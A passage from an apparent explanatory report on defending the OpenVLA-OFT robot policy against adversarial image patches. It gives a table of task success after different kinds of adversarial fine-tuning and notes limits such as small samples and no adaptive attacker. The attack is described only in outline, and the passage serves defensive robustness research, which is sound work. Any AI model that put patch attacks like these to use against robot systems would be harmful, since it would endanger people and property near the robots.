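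An adversarially trained policy adds no such delay. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT in several ways and switched to a fine-tuned version either 0.4 or 2 seconds after the attack took effect, with the patch still in view. They trained one version on ordinary training pictures with patches pasted in and another on situations the robot had reached under attack.

| Task success | Long, switched at 0.4 s | Long, switched at 2 s | Goal, switched at 0.4 s | Goal, switched at 2 s |
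|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary image changes | 7.7% | 7.7% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Patches in ordinary scenes | 48.7% | 21.8% | 85.7% | 45.2% |
| Situations reached under attack | 47.4% | 20.5% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

Training on patches helped a great deal, but training on ordinary image changes, such as altered colours, did not help. Success without a patch stayed close to that of the original policy. The test patches were new, but Wu and colleagues do not report optimising any against the fine-tuned policies, so an adaptive attacker might do better. The samples are also small, with 26 or 28 starting situations for each set of tasks. The original policy could have recovered from all of these situations without the patch.

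The two kinds of patch training gave similar results, and the timing of the switch to the fine-tuned policy mattered much more than which kind was used. A developer could avoid the delay by using that policy from the start, since it performed about as well as the original when there was no patch.
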